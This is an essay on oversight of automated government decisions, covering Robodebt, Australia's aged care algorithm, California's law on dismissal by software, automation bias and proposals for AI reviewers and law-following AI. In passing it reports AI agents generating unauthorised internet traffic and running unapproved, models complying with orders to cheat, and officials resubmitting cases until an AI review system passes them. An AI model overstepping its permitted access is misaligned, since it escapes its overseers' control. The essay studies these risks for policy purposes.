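The pressure to remove human delay is strongest in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. Giving operators more time to check targets might save friendly aircraft, but it might also leave too little time to stop an enemy missile.

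Rivals can agree to keep some delays. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other is keeping humans in control, but both have a strong reason to do so anyway, because a false alarm could destroy them both. A government has much less reason to keep a delay that mainly protects other people, such as civilians abroad or its own critics.

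Rivalry explains less about why ordinary government offices automate. Australia's welfare department introduced Robodebt to recover more money without hiring more staff, and a government with no foreign rivals could want the same.

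## Ways to keep correction as fast as action

An office that automates to save money can still limit the harm it does. In the benefits office, the number of wrong demands depended on how many cases the office handled each day, what share it got wrong and how long correction took. Deliberate delay reduces the number of cases handled each day. A person who can stop a decision reduces the share of mistakes, and an AI system that declines unlawful orders might do the same. Faster oversight reduces the time correction takes.

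### Starting small and waiting

In a staged rollout, an institution tries a new system on a few cases and expands it only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a fault in the benefits office's software causes an error in one letter in ten and takes 30 working days to find. In that time, the office would send 6,000 wrong letters if it started with 2,000 letters a day, but only 60 if it started with 20 a day.

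Small trials can miss rare faults, however:

chance that a trial contains no example of a fault = (1 − q)ⁿ

Here q is the share of cases with the fault and n is the number of cases in the trial. In a trial of 20 letters a day for 30 days, a fault that affects one letter in a thousand has a 55 per cent chance of not appearing in any of the 600 letters. In a second stage, with 200 letters a day for another 30 days, that chance falls below 1 per cent, though someone still has to notice the wrong letters.

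A ministry could also limit volume permanently:

highest daily volume = tolerable number of wrong decisions / (share wrong × correction delay)

If the ministry would tolerate 1,500 uncorrected wrong demands at any one time and a tenth of its letters are wrong, a correction time of 300 days limits it to 50 letters a day. Cutting that time to 30 days would raise the limit to 500. Such a limit gives managers a reason to speed up appeals, because they may then send more letters. It also gives them a reason to understate the share of mistakes, so somebody else should measure it.

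Waiting periods are most useful before decisions that are hard to undo. Under a 1976 law, American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, because regulators had found it difficult to separate companies that had already combined. Better evidence comes from handgun sales. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin estimated in 2017 that waiting periods reduced gun homicides in American states by about 17 per cent. But a buyer may calm down within a few days, whereas a ministry that has budgeted for a scheme will probably want it just as much a month later.

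Delay therefore helps an institution mainly if someone uses the time to check. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies building advanced AI publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent reviewers took to check it. The companies would also state in advance which checks they must finish before the next step. The paper doesn't treat the two times as a measure of safety, because a long review can still be poor. It gives more weight to "review debt", which is problems with one system that are still unresolved when work on the next begins. For example, engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised internet traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

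Australia's recent reform of care for older people shows how a delay can fail to achieve its purpose. According to Mondaq's *A pause with purpose* (2025), the government postponed the reform from July to November 2025, at a cost of up to A$900 million, because care providers and the public weren't ready. The reform included an algorithm that decides how much help people get at home. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations the government had cited covered earlier versions of the system, according to UA.News' *Омбудсман Австралії назвав алгоритм оцінки догляду за літніми несправедливим*, which relayed a report from The Guardian. So the four-month delay doesn't seem to have produced a proper test of the version people faced.

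### What delay costs the people who wait

The main objection to delay is that it also holds up benefits, treatment and permits. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2020 that about 110,000 Americans had died over twelve years while waiting for a final decision on their disability benefit appeals. Many would have died anyway, but some spent their last months without money they were owed.

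Slow procedure can also delay protection. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the US government took three years to change one number, its limit on fine soot in the air. Officials processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page introduction to the tighter limit, which the Environmental Protection Agency expected to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 alone.

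Part of the answer is to delay only the harmful action. The benefits office could send demands slowly and pay arrears immediately. If it used the staged rollout above for arrears, it would send 6,600 letters in the first 60 working days instead of 120,000, and some of the other 113,400 people would wait up to twelve weeks for their money. Delaying demands equally would cost the ministry only a little interest.

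But quick payments can do harm too. The British carers who received money they weren't entitled to had to repay thousands of pounds later, so an office that pays first and checks later should check soon, or bear the cost of its own mistakes. Decisions about medical treatment are harder still, because an insurer can injure a patient by refusing a drug and a regulator can injure one by approving it. Permits have no safe default either, since one application may be for a clinic and another for a refinery. In each case it seems best to delay whichever decision would be harder to reverse if it were wrong. The main weakness of deliberate delay is probably that this judgement is open to political pressure, and that opponents of a project can use any waiting period to obstruct it.

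### Who can say no?

A second approach puts a person between the system and its effects. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that this person must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it before it is too late, and must be accountable for failing to do so. Someone who can only warn or publish a report does not have control in this sense.

One proposal is that every institution that builds or uses advanced AI should tell the public who inside it can say no, who outside it checks its decisions, and what happens when AI develops faster than anyone can check it. An adequate answer must include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way of stopping that somebody has used or tested, so "a manager reviews every case" would not be enough. An institution that has never stopped anything can answer honestly by saying so. Under this proposal, the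 most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them.

The paper applies the same idea to AI agents, which may keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved to another job. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date. In a 2026 survey cited in the paper, 82 per cent of organisations had found unapproved agents running. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is only a rough guide.

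In support, Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, including referees, juries and the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line. These examples show that such arrangements are possible but don't measure how much harm they prevent. Some failed. The Swiss bank regulator had strong powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that personal responsibility can make people choose whichever decision is easiest to defend, as when a surgeon protects his record by refusing the sickest patients. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

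### California's law on dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed a law requiring human involvement when employers use software to discipline or dismiss employees. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said AI must remain a tool that humans control. The law takes effect in July 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work.

The text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. Employers that rely *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the result, for example with personnel files or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the result or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employee must receive a written notice and can ask for a description of the data about them. Once someone proves that an employer used an automated system to make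 the decision, the employer must show that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system.

National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) points out that the law doesn't define "primarily", so an employer may claim that the software was only one of several factors. The reviewer may also use the same data that produced the result. If a company's records wrongly show that a driver missed three shifts, they will support the software's low score. An earlier version of the law, described in a California Legislature committee analysis, would have required an investigation to gather supporting information.

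Enforcement also looks weak. Successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a provision that would have let workers sue under the law themselves. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review cost a company $60 in a manager's time and the penalty were its only risk, skipping the review would save money whenever the chance of a penalty was below 12 per cent. The real risk is higher because courts can also award damages and legal costs in cases brought by the state.

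### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's Royal Commission recommended in July 2023 that the government consider a common legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted both recommendations but mostly promised to "consider" the reforms (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023). It consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). It was still consulting in September 2026, more than three years after the recommendations, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who introduced her own bill that month.

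Some smaller changes have come sooner. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that legislation must expressly authorise a system before the system can make administrative decisions under it. But when the Information Commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies that had such authority, only 17 per cent disclosed in their official information pages that they used automated decisions (Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting*).

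When the Australian government introduced its aged care algorithm, it went against expert advice by removing staff's power to override the results, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. A trained assessor interviews the older person and enters the answers, and the algorithm sets the level of funding. A mistake of one level can change a person's support by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. By mid-2026, 834 people had asked the department to review their results, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

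The Ombudsman concluded in October 2026 that the government should change the law so that assessors can correct the algorithm (Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*). His investigation did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy (SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, 2026), so nobody knows how many results are wrong. The government had wanted consistent decisions for thousands of people, which is reasonable because two assessors can treat the same person differently. It could have kept most of that consistency by letting assessors override the algorithm with a written reason each time.

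### Do reviewers notice when the machine is wrong?

People tend to trust a usually reliable machine too much, which psychologists call *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that warned them of most problems. When it failed to warn them of a problem, these students noticed it about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had no computer.

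Experienced reviewers are better at catching automated errors, but they still miss many. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced group gave the correct rating 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

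But officials may defer to advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. When Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested more than 1,300 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair, the civil servants followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. People who overrule a machine are also often wrong. In a study of American bail decisions, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang estimated that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent did better.

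A rule that requires a human reviewer is a weak safeguard unless someone measures the reviewers' performance. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly couldn't do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies could make faulty systems seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to prove that oversight worked before they relied on it.

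Planting known mistakes is one way to test whether reviewers catch real ones. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. If the benefits office planted 50 wrong demands a month and its reviewers stopped 20, they would be catching 40 per cent of mistakes, give or take 14 percentage points. This would also provide the tested stop that Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that participants made fewer such errors when they had to account for their accuracy, which supports the demand for a named person.

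### Officials who sign what others have prepared

Even attentive reviewers can make poor decisions if someone else chooses what they see. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares leaders who rely on AI with Chinese emperors who relied on their ministers. The emperor kept the formal right to decide but couldn't read every report, so whoever selected the reports and drafted the replies gained much of the real power.

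Under the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. Over time the eunuchs gained the power to put some reports first and delay others, and so to influence which problems the emperor considered urgent. By bypassing the bureaucracy to save time, the emperors had unintentionally given up control.

Niu argues that software that searches and ranks files and drafts recommendations can acquire similar influence. A busy official has good reason to approve a polished draft, because approving it takes a minute and reconstructing the evidence behind it may take a day. This can happen without AI, as when Australian ministers approved Robodebt from a proposal that didn't mention averaging.

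Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. This fits his theory that efficient administrations hide their failures, but it also fits the simpler explanation that they have fewer failures. Niu recognises this and presents the comparison only as a test of plausibility. He recommends "auditable friction", such as a record of which documents the software showed an official and which it left out. The record would help an investigator later, but an official who has no time to read the documents is unlikely to check it when making the decision.

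### AI that checks decisions nobody would have read

The third approach is to speed up the checking. Caputo argues that American government has become harder to supervise as its work has grown more technical. Courts and Congress responded by requiring agencies to keep more records and give more reasons, but this made agencies slower and no easier to understand. AI could reduce this burden by summarising a long record in plain language, identifying the assumptions behind a decision and letting a judge or a citizen ask questions about it.

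The benefits office can show what this might achieve. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 2,000 letters each night, flags 80 per cent of the 200 wrong ones, and mistakenly flags 5 per cent of the 1,800 right ones:

| | Clerks check every letter | Clerks check flagged letters |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to check each day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Clerks needed, at ten minutes a letter | About 42 | About 5 |
| Wrong letters that still go out | 0 | 40 |

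The table assumes that a clerk who telephones the employer always finds the truth. Even with 40 wrong letters a day, only 2 per cent of cases would end in a wrong demand, compared with 5 per cent in the original office. The reviewer would need only about five of its twenty clerks.

These rates are invented, but software already does similar work. The US Social Security Administration uses a program called Insight to search draft disability decisions for about 30 kinds of possible mistake, such as a finding that contradicts an earlier part of the same decision.

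Caputo proposes three legal conditions for government use of AI. Agencies would have to keep a *Model and System Dossier* for each system they use in a decision, recording its purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. Under a *material-model-change trigger*, an agency whose update to a system effectively changed a rule would have to follow the procedure for changing rules. Courts would practise *deference to audit*, giving more weight to an agency's decisions if it had tested its AI against set standards of accuracy and fairness. One audit can cover thousands of decisions, so the work of oversight could grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

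Robodebt is a useful test of these conditions. Officials might have had to write down in a dossier that the software averaged yearly pay, and a proper audit would have compared its debts with real payslips. The trigger might have applied when the department replaced requests to employers with averaging, though that change began before the software was ready. Australia's jobseeker software would probably not have set off the trigger, because only the law changed. A dossier would therefore also need to list the laws a system depends on, so that someone reviews the system when one of them changes.

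The main weakness of AI oversight is that a reviewer with the same information as the original system will repeat many of its mistakes. An AI that checked Robodebt's sums would have found them correct, because the fault was the missing fortnightly figures. Good oversight needs independent information, such as a payslip or a telephone call, and getting it may still take time. As the model of harm and delay showed, earlier detection also achieves little if courts and ministries act no faster. An agency might also learn to write reasons that satisfy the reviewing AI, just as some companies write reports that satisfy their auditors.

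Caputo's proposal is a legal argument, and he doesn't report a test of it. He thinks existing AI could do the basic work if agencies test it in each field. He also hopes that AI could one day establish whether an agency's decision was correct, not just well documented, but that depends on research that hasn't yet succeeded.

### AI that declines unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that an AI agent should serve its user only within the law. They worry about AI "henchmen", agents that would commit crimes for whoever controlled them. In high-stakes settings such as government, they want agents to refuse orders to break important laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would place legal duties on the agents themselves, much as the law does with companies.

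Earlier proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think language models make this unnecessary, because they can read laws in ordinary language and reason about them. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection an institution loses when software replaces staff who could refuse orders. But models have often complied with orders to cheat, and they would have to refuse illegal orders reliably, even when the person giving them has disguised them as lawful.

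Someone must also decide what the law means. If the government's own lawyers decide, the protection may fail when people need it most. In 2002, lawyers in the US Justice Department advised that the Central Intelligence Agency could lawfully use waterboarding and other brutal methods on a prisoner. An AI system that accepted their advice would have raised no objection. A court has a better claim to decide than the AI's developer, but courts can be wrong too. Until 2019, the highest Dutch administrative court upheld the repayment rule in the childcare benefits affair, so an AI that followed the law perfectly would have ruined the same families.

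For this reason, law-following AI seems most useful against plainly illegal orders, such as an order to arrest members of parliament to stop them voting. In uncertain cases, the AI could refuse to act until a court or an independent lawyer had ruled, but that would bring back the delay. O'Keefe and his co-authors call their proposal a first step and leave many of these questions open. Law-following AI offers little protection where the law itself is unjust or where a government can rewrite it at will.

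### When a new government inherits the rules

Written rules for AI can also help a government that wants to abuse them. Peterson (2026) points out in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that officials can't use AI in government unless they can show that its decisions are lawful. So they turn broad laws into specific tests, which approve some actions and flag others for review. Peterson calls the boundary between the two the *alignment surface*. It makes violations easier to detect, but a later government can study it to learn which abuses the tests won't flag.

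He gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. With human staff, the leader has to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist. With an AI review system, loyal officials can keep revising a case against an opponent until it passes. If each version has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one version passes is about 14 per cent after three attempts and more than 99 per cent after a hundred. Real officials would probably need fewer attempts, because they would learn from each rejection what the system accepts.

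In Peterson's model, lawmakers first set safeguards, then agencies adopt AI under pressure to save money, and then a new government takes over. The new leader may want to weaken democracy, and can do so openly or by lawful-looking means. Better records deter open violations. But once they have, further reforms that make records and rules more uniform can increase the danger, because they make it easier to learn what will pass as lawful. The model also suggests that a temporary push for savings can leave a lasting risk, since later governments find it hard to stop using the new systems.

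This result is theoretical, and Peterson gives no real case of it. He doesn't want governments to abandon written rules, which also protect people from officials' whims. But his argument conflicts with other reforms. Australia's Royal Commission wanted agencies to make their algorithms available to independent experts, and Caputo's dossiers would document every system in detail. These disclosures could help a hostile minister find gaps to exploit, as well as helping a claimant's lawyer find mistakes.

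A government could reduce this risk by publishing its rules while an independent auditor kept some of the test cases secret. It could also limit how often officials may resubmit a case, record every attempt, and send a random selection of approved cases to human reviewers outside the agency. These measures would make probing slower and easier to detect, but they would work only as long as a new government couldn't replace the auditor.
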